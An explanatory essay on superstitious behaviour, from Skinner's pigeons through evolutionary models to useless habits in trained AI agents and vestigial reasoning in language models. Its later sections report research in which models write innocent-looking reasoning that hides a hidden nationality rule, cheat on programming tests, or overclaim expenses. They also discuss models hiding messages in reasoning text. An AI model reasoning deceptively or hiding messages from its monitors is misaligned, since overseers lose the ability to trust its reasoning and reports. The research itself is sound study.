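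Requiring pigeons to peck to get food changed their behaviour surprisingly little. Birds on this response-dependent schedule showed much the same division between interim and terminal behaviour as birds that received food regardless of what they did, and they pecked no more often. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the requirement mainly determined where the birds pecked.

They explained most of the pecking as stimulus substitution, in which an animal comes to treat a signal for food somewhat as it treats the food. Here the signal is the time since the last feeding. They cited experiments in which pigeons learned to peck a key merely because it lit up a few seconds before each feeding. In a version by Williams and Williams (1969), the birds kept pecking even though each peck cancelled the food. Accidental reinforcement cannot explain that result, since the pecks prevented the reward that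 was supposed to strengthen them.

Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that reward selects among behaviours that an animal already produces for other reasons. If food doesn't depend on behaviour, nothing selects among those behaviours. They compared Skinner's account to breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for colour, then attributing the white offspring to "accidental selection".

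### Food-seeking without pecking

Pecking was less universal than these four birds suggested. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments, mostly with food every 15 seconds and in a larger chamber. Their pigeons usually circled away from the hopper after eating, then returned to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts. In the first experiment, all four birds developed these movements within two sessions, and none pecked the wall.

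Several of the experiments tested accidental reinforcement directly. Timberlake and Lucas trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then switched all four to free food on a timer. The trained responses declined rapidly and the usual wall-directed movements took over, even though the trained responses were frequent at the switch and should have coincided with food often enough to reinforce them. In another experiment, they withheld food for 12 sessions until the birds stood nearly motionless. When the timed feeding resumed, the birds went back to the wall-directed movements, unlike Skinner's bird, which developed a new walking habit.

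Making food depend on what the birds did had only a moderate effect. When they had to stay near the hopper to get food, their wall-directed behaviour did not consistently increase. When staying there cancelled the food, all four birds in a new group still developed the behaviour. One soon replaced it with standing still a short distance away, two gradually did less of it, and one carried on. If accidental rewards were strong enough to create the behaviour, deliberate ones should have changed it more.

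Pecking did appear in some conditions. One of four White King pigeons, a different breed, pecked the wall persistently. Four birds of the usual breed continued for 50 sessions, and two of them eventually pecked in about 20% of observations, but they still made the other wall-directed movements more often. This conflicts with the simple version of stimulus substitution, which predicts that birds will mainly do what food itself makes them do.

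Timberlake and Lucas proposed instead that frequent feeding activates inherited behaviours for finding food, and that the surroundings determine which appear. To test this, they moved the hopper from the wall to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then walked around it with their heads towards the ground, as pigeons do when searching for scattered seed. A third circled the hopper before moving to a side wall, and the fourth mixed the two patterns.

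The circling makes sense for a bird that eats seeds, because it normally finds a few in one place and then moves on. In other researchers' experiments, pigeons that received water stayed near the source after drinking. The wall-directed movements are harder to interpret. Timberlake and Lucas noticed that they resemble young pigeons' begging for food, but did not establish that they come from it.

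### Interim behaviour as a clock

The interim activities that Staddon and Simmelhag observed came in a strict order. A bird might skip one, but once its behaviour had settled, it never performed one out of sequence. A simple chain, in which each activity triggers the next, did not explain the timing. For example, a bout of an activity was shorter if it began later in the interval. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the time since the last feeding was the main influence on when each activity started and stopped.

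In *A Behavioral Theory of Timing* (1988), Peter Killeen and J. Gregor Fetterman proposed that such activities help animals judge time. In their model, an internal pacemaker produces pulses at irregular intervals, and the pulses move the animal through a series of states. Each state tends to go with a particular activity, so a pigeon that has finished turning and started pecking has a cue that food is near.

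The pacemaker runs faster when food is more frequent, which keeps the relative accuracy of timing constant. If it takes n pulses to reach the end of an interval T, the average gap between pulses is T/n. For pulses that arrive at random with this average gap, the time to the nth pulse has a standard deviation of

T / √n

With 16 pulses, for instance, the typical error is a quarter of the interval, or 3 seconds for a 12-second interval and 15 seconds for a one-minute interval.

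If the birds use their activities as a clock, a movement that has no effect on the food can still be useful. Staddon and Simmelhag's birds had only two seconds to eat at each feeding, so being at the hopper on time mattered. But the regular order of the activities does not prove that they do this, because an independent sense of time could produce the same order. A better test is to prevent an activity and see whether the animal's timing gets worse.

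### What remains disputed

It is well established that hungry pigeons fed frequently on a timer develop stereotyped, time-dependent behaviour, much of which is common across birds. This happens even when the food does not depend on what the birds do. Researchers disagree about where the movements come from and whether accidental reinforcement contributes to them.

| Explanation | Source of the repeated behaviour | Main difficulty |
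|---|---|---|
| Accidental reinforcement | Whatever the bird was doing when food arrived | Birds gave up the behaviour that most often coincided with food |
| Stimulus substitution | The bird's normal response to food, now triggered by the passage of time | Many birds rarely peck |
| Inherited food-seeking | Ways of searching for food that suit the surroundings | The purpose of the wall-directed movements is unclear |

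Skinner did not accept the criticism. In an extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he says he repeated the demonstration many times and that the birds' rituals took an "unpredictable" form. Koichi Ono, in his 1990 review *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, also questions whether the later experiments replicate the original, since they concentrate on behaviour after it has settled. Skinner may have seen more varied behaviour early in training. Timberlake and Lucas considered this possibility, but had no strong evidence that early variety lasts.

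Accidental reinforcement could also maintain a response that it did not create. Richard Herrnstein reported in 1966 that pigeons that had earned food by pecking a key kept pecking after the food became free. He thought that chance pairings of pecks and food maintained the habit. Timberlake and Lucas thought the pecking persisted because it is already part of a pigeon's feeding behaviour, and noted that their own birds had quickly stopped turning and wall-pecking. They also argued that accidental maintenance should make birds behave more differently from one another over time, whereas theirs seemed to become more alike. They admitted that they could not rule out accidental maintenance.

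Killeen's work in the 1970s suggests that pigeons can often tell when they are not responsible for an event. Mills (2011), in *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*, reports that Killeen let the birds indicate whether a result came from their own action or from chance, and that they did as well as people given the same task. In the title of Killeen's paper, *Superstition: A Matter of Bias, Not Detectability*, "detectability" refers to how well an animal can tell the two cases apart, and "bias" to how willing it is to treat a doubtful result as its own doing. An animal could be good at telling them apart and still tend to act when in doubt, if missing a real effect does more harm than acting for nothing.

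### Experiments with people

A person can believe in luck without acting on it, or press a button repeatedly out of boredom without believing that it does anything. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* treats superstitions mainly as beliefs that rest on a false idea of causation and may not show in behaviour. The pigeon experiments measure only behaviour. Staddon later criticised Skinner for inviting readers to empathise with the bird and so persuading them to extend the result to human superstition.

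In 1987, Ono tested people under conditions close to the pigeons'. According to the abstract, which the Behaviorist Book Club reprints, he gave 20 undergraduates access to three large levers but did not ask them to do anything in particular. A counter added points on a fixed or variable schedule of 30 or 60 seconds, and a red lamp and a short buzzer accompanied each point. Three coloured signals also appeared, with no consistent relation to the points or to the students' actions.

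Three of the 20 students (15%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 36%) developed persistent superstitious behaviour. One repeated a pattern of lever pulls, another kept touching things around the booth, and the third responded differently depending on the signal's colour, much like Morse and Skinner's pigeons. Accidental rewards can therefore accompany odd habits in people, but most of these students did not develop a lasting one.

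Other human experiments are often hard to interpret. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* points out that researchers tend to attribute any increase in responding to reinforcement, although the schedule itself may provoke activity. Many participants also fail to develop habits of their own, and some studies rely on what people say caused the reward. Instructions can add to the problem. In one experiment, the researchers told participants to keep the word "good" on a computer screen, which implied that their actions could keep it there.

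Other people may help a superstition survive. Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues (2018), in *Behavior and illusions*, used a procedure in which new participants replaced earlier ones. Superstitious behaviour faded in people who worked alone but lasted in those exposed to others' behaviour. This could explain why Ono's solitary students rarely kept a ritual while communities preserve theirs for generations, though a laboratory task differs greatly from a tradition.

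### The illusion of control

Research on the illusion of control asks people directly how much influence they think they have. The correct answer depends on a comparison, which psychologists write as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If ΔP is zero, the outcome is just as likely without the action as with it. Suppose someone presses a button on 36 of 40 occasions and a light comes on after 27 of the presses. The light also comes on in three of the four occasions without a press. Both rates are 75%, so the button does nothing. But the person has seen 27 apparent successes and has only four occasions without a press to compare them with.

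Helena Matute (1996) showed that superstitious behaviour depends on the person's aim. In her experiment, students heard loud noises from a computer and could not control when they stopped. Students asked to stop the noises responded at nearly every opportunity and tended to believe that their responses worked. Those asked to find out how much control they had sometimes held back, and were much better at recognising that they had none. Later work by Matute and colleagues also found stronger illusions of control in people who acted more often.

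People can develop an illusion of control even when they reason well about the evidence. Someone who wants an unpleasant noise to stop has good reason to try to stop it every time, but then they never see whether it would have stopped anyway. They could find out by occasionally doing nothing, though this can seem reckless if the outcome matters.

People also differ in how prone they are to the illusion. PsyPost's *An altered perception of illusory control* describes an experiment by Oren Griffiths and colleagues with 160 college students, in which those who perceived more illusory control tended to be more superstitious. The association does not show which causes the other.

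### When acting on a false connection pays

Some biologists argue that evolution should produce a certain amount of superstition, because avoiding it completely would mean missing real causes. Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko set out the argument in *The Evolution of Superstitious and Superstition-like Behaviour* (2009). An animal hears a rustle that may come from a predator. Let p be the probability that it does, b the benefit of fleeing from a real predator, and c the cost of fleeing. Compared with staying put, fleeing from every rustle gains pb − c on average, so natural selection favours it when

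pb > c

Suppose a mouse loses 1 unit of food by fleeing and gains 100 units by escaping a cat. If cats cause 2% of rustles, the expected gain from fleeing, pb, is 2 units, which is more than the 1 unit lost. Over 50 rustles, a mouse that always flees loses 50 units and gains 100 on average, although 49 of its 50 flights are typically unnecessary. Fleeing breaks even when cats cause 1% of rustles. If they caused only one in 200, the mouse would do better to ignore every rustle.

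A mouse that flees in this case is not really making a mistake, since rustles do predict cats. Foster and Kokko extended the model to events that are never connected. If 4% of rustles in the grass come from cats, rustles in the trees never do, and the two are equally common, a mouse that can't tell them apart faces an overall risk of 2% and should still flee from both. It then runs from the wind in the trees every time, for no benefit. If it could tell the sounds apart, the superstition would disappear even with the same costs.

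The animal in this model does not learn from experience. Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt (2011) added learning by treating the choice as a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers. The learner knows what one lever pays but not what the other pays. Pulling the unfamiliar lever may lose money, but the result could improve later choices. A superstition is a preference for the lever that pays less.

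An invented example shows why superstitions that take little effort last. A fisher makes a catch on 50% of trips without a lucky charm. The fisher thinks there is a 30% chance that the charm raises this to 70%, and a 70% chance that it does nothing. If q is the fisher's current probability that the charm works, carrying it adds an expected 0.2q catches per trip. A fisher who considers only the next trip should carry the charm as long as 0.2q is greater than the effort of carrying it, measured in catches.

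A catch with the charm multiplies the odds that it works by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and an empty trip multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If carrying the charm on a trip is as bad as losing 0.02 catches, the fisher should give it up when q falls below 10%, which takes three empty trips in a row. If it is only as bad as losing 0.001 catches, the threshold is 0.5%, which takes nine empty trips in a row. If the charm is useless and good and bad trips come in their usual mix, the fisher takes about 18 trips on average to give it up in the first case and 54 in the second.

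Abbott and Sherratt likewise found that superstitions are more likely when their drawbacks are small compared with the benefit they seem to offer, and when the learner already believes in them. A colleague's account, Katatrepsis' *Evolution of superstition* (2011), adds that having more time to learn makes superstitions less likely. In the more cautious abstract that Mills reproduces, the effect of extra trials depends on the learner's initial beliefs. A believer with many trials has time to discover that a charm is useless. A sceptic with few trials may never try the charm, but one with many has reason to test it and may be convinced by a lucky run.

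These models show that natural selection could favour some superstition, but not that it explains the behaviour of Skinner's pigeons. Timberlake and Lucas offer a different evolutionary explanation, in which normally useful ways of finding food appear in a cage, where they don't help. The inequality also doesn't require a false belief, since the mouse could judge the risk at exactly 2% and still run. Efferson, McKay and Fehr, in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, therefore separate the effect of the present consequences of errors on people's choices from biases that evolved under past consequences, and consider copying other people as a third possible cause. Killeen admires Abbott and Sherratt's model but told Mills that it leaves out something simpler, which is that knocking on wood gives people a semblance of control, "and that feels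 good".

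## How an action that does nothing comes to be repeated

A single successful attempt makes every action in it more likely, much as Skinner thought food made his pigeons repeat whatever they had been doing when it arrived. Over many attempts, however, a useless action should become no more likely on average, so a useless habit that lasts needs further explanation.

### Why the average push is zero

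PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods, which change a model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives the general formula, which becomes simple for a choice between two options. Suppose the bug-fixing agent adds a comment with probability p, and a single parameter θ, the log-odds of adding it, controls the choice. An attempt with the comment raises θ by an amount proportional to (1 − p) times the reward. An attempt without it lowers θ by an amount proportional to p times the reward. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives

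average push on θ = p(1 − p) × [Q(s, comment) − Q(s, no comment)]

If the comment has no effect on the reward, the two action values are equal and the average push towards either option is zero. Subtracting V(s) or a group average from the reward makes each update less noisy but does not change this result.

The condition is strict. The result does not apply to a comment that reminds the agent to check something, because that comment affects the reward through the agent's later choices. The reward must also be accurate, so the result does not apply if a judge gives higher scores for comments. The result also describes the basic method. PPO and GRPO add a limit on how far one update can change a probability, and this limit can upset the balance, as later experiments with random rewards illustrate.

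The result holds even if the comment appears mostly in successful attempts. If an agent adds comments mainly when a repair is already going well, the comments receive a lot of positive credit. But omitting the comment in repairs that go equally well also receives positive credit, which makes comments less likely. *RTPO* (2026) separates the advantage of a whole attempt into three parts: how good the situation already was, what the action added, and what happened by chance afterwards. For a useless action, the second part is zero and the other two cancel out on average, though not necessarily in a single batch.

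### Sampling noise

If an agent attempts the same task eight times and succeeds in four, group-based training gives each success a credit of +1 and each failure −1. A useless action might occur, by chance, in three of the successes and one of the failures.

| | Successes | Failures | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the act | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Attempts without it | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The update makes the act more probable, and such accidents are not rare. If four of the eight attempts contain the act and it has no connection with success, the four successes can be distributed among the attempts in 70 equally likely ways. The act gains 2 in 16 of them, loses 2 in another 16, and has no net change in 36. It gains 4 in one of the remaining two and loses 4 in the other.

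Gains and losses in the act's probability cancel out on average, but in a single training run the probability can still drift far in one direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene becomes common by chance in a small population. The noise fades as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so an act that drifts to either extreme tends to stay there. In the standard genetic model, a variant that makes no difference to survival takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. If training worked the same way, and a model had 1,000 unrelated useless acts that each started at a probability of 2%, the model would eventually perform about 20 of them every time. A real training run may end long before that, and its updates need not match the genetic model exactly.

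Larger batches reduce this noise, but they do less to reduce a second effect, which amplifies small differences between equally good options. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a simple policy with GRPO on a task with three correct tokens. Even when all three started equally likely, the policy collapsed onto one of them within 300 steps.

Chance gives one option a small lead, which grows because the policy samples that option more often. Suppose a policy chooses one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time. Its average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The average update toward each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.16 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the first pulls further ahead even though it is no better.

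This is consistent with the zero average push, which applied to a separate decision about whether to add a comment. But if a model in effect chooses between a correct repair with a comment, a correct repair without one and a wrong repair, training makes both correct repairs more likely at the expense of the wrong one, and the more common of the two gains more. Once the wrong repair has disappeared, neither correct repair has an advantage, and only drift changes how often each appears.

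### Lost purpose, shared parameters and wrong estimates

An agent can keep repeating an action that no longer helps. Suppose that early in training, writing "I should check the leap-year rule" raises the chance that the agent checks the rule from 30% to 80%, and checking raises the chance of a correct repair from 40% to 90%. The sentence then adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the success rate, so training strengthens it. Training also strengthens the check itself. Once the agent always checks, with or without the sentence, the sentence adds nothing, and training neither strengthens nor weakens it. The agent can therefore keep writing it indefinitely unless the developers penalise length. This may partly explain why agents write reasoning text that no longer affects the answer.

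**Rewarding useful actions can make useless ones more common.** The calculation above gave the comment its own parameter, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its choices. Running the tests after an edit is useful, so training makes it more probable. The same update may also make the agent more likely to run the tests when it has changed nothing, because the command is identical and the situations look alike. The useless run can therefore become common even though the updates from its own rewards average zero.

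**A learned value estimate can rise by mistake when the agent performs the act.** Suppose a critic's estimate rises by 0.1 whenever the agent adds a comment, while the real chance of success stays the same. If the algorithm relies entirely on the critic, the average push toward commenting is p(1 − p) × 0.1, where p is the probability that the agent adds a comment. At p = 0.5, the push is 0.025. Value models may or may not make such errors in practice. Only this route leads directly to a ritual as defined here, because the act raises an estimate of success. The other routes lead to inert habits, which become rituals only if an evaluator also rewards them.

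A habit becomes harder to remove as it becomes more common, however it started. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an act that appears in half of all attempts and about 0.01 for one that appears in 99%. If the developers penalise the act, the average push against it is about 25 times weaker in the second case because the agent so rarely tries the alternative.

### The Invest experiment

Researchers used the word "superstition" for a trained game-playing agent before language-model agents existed. In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues built several games whose rewards lead a learner away from the best strategy. In one, Invest, the player collects a few coins and can then give points to three bankers by walking onto them. A banker takes the points, disappears and returns later with a larger sum.

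| Banker | Points taken | Points returned | Delay in ticks | Profit per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.07 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0.06 |

Bontrager and colleagues used an algorithm with a critic to train five agents from different random starts, for five million frames each. The untrained agents invested with all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. Then they learned to avoid the immediate loss of points, and stopped investing with Blue first, then Red and finally Green.

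Later, the agents returned to Green with a strange routine. After investing, each agent ran to a corner on the far right of the board, waited until the banker came back, and then ran to invest again. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one. The run had no effect on the payment, and the agents would have earned more by waiting next to the banker. They averaged 69.6 points. The best of six planning programs, which could simulate the game's rules, averaged 190.12, but the other five averaged between 1.0 and 17.53.

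Bontrager and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the agent happened to be in the corner when an early payment arrived and kept going back there, much as Skinner thought his pigeons repeated whatever they were doing when food arrived. The second is that the walk serves as a timer. It takes about as long as the banker's delay, so the agent's position on the board shows roughly when the payment is due.

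The idea that the walk served as a timer explains more than the idea that the corner was simply where the agent happened to be. If chance had set the waiting place, it should have varied between runs, but all five agents went to the far right. The training method also made the walk useful. It counted actual rewards over only five steps and relied on the critic's estimates for anything later, so credit for a reward 30 ticks away had to pass through those estimates. Crossing the board changed what the critic saw at every step, which helped show how much time had passed; standing still would have given it little sign of this.

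Chance may still have decided between the top and bottom corners. The experiment had no condition that would separate the explanations. One such condition would be a visible countdown, which should make the walk unnecessary if the walk serves as a timer.

Schubert (2022) explains in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* that most algorithms give more credit to actions closer in time to the reward, which is a poor guide when the reward is delayed. With a typical discount of 1% per step, an investment made 30 steps before the payment gets about 74% as much credit as the last action before the payment, although only the investment mattered.

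### Policy confounding

An agent that settles on one way of doing a task encounters a narrower range of situations. Some things then always occur together because of how the agent behaves, and it may come to rely on that pattern. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and gives the everyday example of a person who flips the light switch when leaving a room without noticing that the lights are already off.

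Let Φ(s) be the features of the state s that the agent's policy uses. The policy π confounds these features if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of difference appears in what happens next. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent reaches a state with these features by its usual route. The right side is the reward when an experimenter could have put the agent in any state with the same features.

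In the main experiment, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour. It earns 1 point for the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong goal, and loses 0.1 per step. A trained agent takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other. From then on, the agent can forget the signal, because its own location shows which goal to choose.

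Suau and colleagues tested this by adding a patch of ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other. For agents trained with PPO, performance in the icy maze improved at first, then fell once they had committed to fixed paths. Their performance in the original maze did not reveal the problem.

More varied experience helped. DQN, an algorithm that also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, coped with the ice when it kept the last 100,000 steps but got worse when it kept only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones protected PPO in this maze, but random actions were not enough in a second task, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

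Suau later found that the method of assigning credit to actions also matters. In the key task, an agent trained on raw action values ignored whether it had the key, while one trained on advantages did not. If the policy already takes the best action 90% of the time, walking towards the door with the key has an advantage of only 0.006, while walking there without it has an advantage of −0.994. The rare mistake therefore changes the policy much more than the familiar case does. Rescaling the advantages in every batch, as most versions of PPO do, removed this protection. GRPO also rescales its advantages, but the experiments did not include it.

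Confounding could lead an agent to repeat a useful action in situations where it does nothing. If the bug-fixing agent always edits the code before its fourth step, "run the tests at step four" works as well in training as "run the tests after an edit". When an edit fails to save, an agent following the first rule runs the tests on unchanged code, which cannot show anything new. Suau and colleagues experimented only with small grid worlds and leave open how often the effect occurs in realistic settings.

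*Experience Rot* (2026) provides the closest evidence from language-model agents. It tested six models on tools that had changed since the agents last used them. When agents had done the earlier task themselves, they succeeded 46% of the time, and only 30% checked the stored result after their first change. When they were given a handwritten history that included such a check, 84% checked and 88% succeeded. The agents repeated the procedure in their history, and a procedure without a check works well until the tool changes. Their parameters did not change during the experiment, so the habit came from the text they were given rather than from training.

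### Mistaken credit in an agent's memory

Many agents now learn by keeping notes on past attempts and reading them before new ones. The zero-average-push result does not protect these agents from learning useless actions. A policy gradient compares attempts that include an action with attempts that do not, whereas an agent may write a permanent lesson after a single attempt.

Some systems store numbers as well as text. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EARN, an agent that plays text adventures and similar games. EARN selects its best attempt from each block of attempts and credits the actions that led up to a rise in the score, giving later actions more credit. If four actions lead up to a door opening, the credits might be 0.4 for fetching the key, 0.6 for walking to the door, 0.8 for looking around the room and 1.0 for unlocking the door. Looking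 around the room then gets twice as much credit as fetching the key.

EARN compares an action's credit with the credits of other actions in the same situation, which can correct undue credit for a useless action if the agent has tried the alternatives. It also gives less credit for reaching a score already reached several times, because Sun and colleagues noticed that older methods kept favouring actions that only repeated the same result. In the last few attempts, EARN replays a stored sequence of actions wherever the situation matches, so it would also repeat any useless steps. It had the best or joint best final scores in 31 of 33 settings, but the experiments did not test whether each replayed step was necessary.

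*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) is the most careful test of luck in agent memory, and its analysis was registered in advance. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent could do a recurring task with either of two tools, one clearly more reliable. A model read about one previous run, whose result the experimenter had assigned, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh copy of the model then received that lesson, the previous result and a log of at least 180 runs of each tool, and chose a tool for the next run. The table gives the share of choices that went to the less reliable tool, averaged across 11 models.

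| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded by chance | 0.4% | 0.3% |

A single unlucky failure could therefore make an agent abandon a good tool, but a lucky success hardly ever made it adopt a bad one. Skinner's account predicts that lucky successes would have a clear effect too. They may not have had one because the agent could easily see from the log which tool was better. An agent without a log might respond differently.

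Part of the effect may also be reasonable caution. When the log included a statement that failures were independent of one another, the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 when the statement was absent. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool was currently broken.

After the better tool failed by chance, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse one 39.1% of the time with the lesson in memory, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Changing the instructions for writing lessons made the worse choice less common. Asking the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand lowered the average rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the model to answer that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

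Other studies show lucky or unsupported successes leading to later failures. In an early version of the system described in *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to find a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, and the accepted answer was "N/A". The model that wrote lessons for the agent could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no project qualified. The agent then returned "N/A" on three related tasks that did have qualifying projects, and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version hid the accepted answer and filtered out lucky successes, and the agent succeeded every time. Because both changes came in the same version, the comparison does not show which one mattered.

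A memory can also preserve a connection that makes no sense. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent doubled its result to 122, even though it recognised that the correct answer was 61.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) measured this kind of reliance on household tasks designed to contain misleading associations. Adding a memory system raised one model's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%. But when a hidden common cause linked two unrelated things, the model's reliance on the false link rose from 7.3% to 61.8%. Acting on a false link also produces new records that seem to support it. Because the misleading associations were built into the tasks, these figures don't measure how often such links arise on their own.

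Text in a memory file is easier to test than a habit stored in a model's parameters, because researchers can delete it and see what changes. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 Claude agents on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task, then gave them specific goals. One agent had recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this false belief, the agent built significantly taller towers in five one-hour tests. The agent had not learned to throw blocks through reward, so the mistake came from how it interpreted the evidence.

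Agents can run a similar test before saving a lesson. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that lessons from single attempts often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, especially when the lessons were broad. Their system tries each lesson temporarily and compares performance with and without it. The trials include tasks where the lesson should help, tasks chosen to expose overgeneralisation, and tasks the agent could already do. With this test, 3.6% of the lessons the agent kept were harmful.

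## Reasoning text that no longer affects the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often reward only the answer. This can leave a model writing text that no longer affects its answer, like the agent that kept writing a reminder about leap years after it had learned to check the rule anyway. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) proposed that much of the reasoning in trained models no longer has a function, and compared it to the vestigial organs that evolution leaves in place.

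A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through its network. Early in training, the model may need several written steps to reach a decision. Later it may learn to make the same decision in a single pass, so the written steps are no longer needed. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which reasoning grew, peaked and then shrank as a model trained on a task. Trained models kept their performance when the researchers removed the reasoning.

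Biddulph also suggests that training can keep text that correlated with reward but never caused it. This part of the account is weaker. Group-based training compares attempts at the same question, and the model writes its reasoning before its answer, so if one kind of reasoning reliably gets more reward than another, it probably leads to better answers. Text that never helped would have to become more common by chance or through parameters it shares with useful text.

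### The loan experiment

Biddulph's main evidence comes from a model trained to assess loan applications. Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model short descriptions of people asking for $5,000, with their age, sex, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. They instructed the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, but rewarded it according to a hidden rule, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. A recommendation that followed this rule earned up to 2 points, and the model could earn another 0.5 for using the required layout and 0.5 for giving a valid answer.

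The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It wrote ordinary financial arguments that fit its answers and never gave nationality as a reason. When a 65-year-old Canadian man's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, the model called the gap a minor concern, but it described a high risk of default for an American with identical finances.

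Arditi then made the trained model answer immediately, without any reasoning.

| Condition | Recommendations that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its reasoning first | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, original instructions | 73.6% |
| No reasoning, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation. That may be right, but the drop is not small. The descriptions were equally likely to be of Canadians or Americans, so guessing would score about 50%. Without its reasoning, the model kept about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

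A different test on the same model suggests that the reasoning does affect the answer. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality and changed the applicant's nationality in the description, but not the reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so they followed the old reasoning rather than the new nationality. The figure was 75% when the model could add to the reasoning before answering.

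The two results are compatible. A commenter on the original post suggested that the model decides from the nationality, writes an argument that fits, and then reads the decision back from the argument because that is easier than finding one word in the description. Arditi and colleagues agreed that the reasoning works as a "reliable cache". The text can therefore affect the answer even when the model could mostly manage without it. Whether the text is an inert habit depends on how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity, and this experiment cannot show that.

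Arditi and colleagues also tried other hidden rules. Training usually made the model cite a factor more often if mentioning it had tended to accompany correct answers before training, and less often if it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Under a rule that approved loans only for people who spent more than they earned, the model learned to call deficits negligible and surpluses too small to support a loan.

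Another commenter described a model that earned more for filing larger expense claims but lost points if it openly planned to lie. The model learned to overclaim while writing innocent reasoning, and it kept overclaiming when the commenter deleted that reasoning. The commenter could not produce a case where the cheating required planning and still escaped the penalty. This task and the loan task are both simple enough to do in a single pass, so they provide little evidence about long problems. Biddulph, when asked about a 20-line proof, expected a partial version of the effect, in which a model could do five lines per pass but still writes all twenty.

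### Would a length penalty remove it?

The main objection to Biddulph's hypothesis is that developers could easily penalise useless text. One commenter guessed that such text would mostly disappear if training was long and included a penalty for length, the test questions were similar to the training questions, and rewards depended only on the result. The commenter thought that Biddulph's examples each failed to meet one of these conditions. In one example, the reward depended on more than the result, because OpenAI also penalised a model for mentioning that it planned to cheat on programming tests. The model came to write long, apparently sincere attempts at the problem before cheating.

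Biddulph replied that a length penalty would probably work, and that the loan model would probably end up writing nothing, but advised against using one. A model under pressure to be brief might learn to hide information in innocent-looking words. The surplus text also gives developers some useful, though unreliable, clues about how the model used to reach its decisions.

Others in the discussion disagree about which policy makes hidden messages more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo wants models to "babble freely", since a model that learns to choose its words carefully may also learn to avoid suspicious ones. Lukas Finnveden points out that long text can hide a message more easily, because each word needs to carry less of it. The commenters offered no measurements of either effect.

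Reasoning sometimes shrinks during training. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models to produce a final answer from several candidate solutions. Their responses quickly became shorter, and the models often repeated the placeholder from their instructions, "reasoning process here", instead of reasoning. Models trained to answer directly were only slightly less accurate. Further reasoning added little because the candidate solutions already contained most of the work.

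### Measuring whether reasoning matters

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the idea on many tasks. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning, cuts the reasoning off after each token in turn and makes the model answer from what remains. If the reasoning has T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its original answer after only the first k of them, and p_T the probability after all of them. Then

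causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer or any other.

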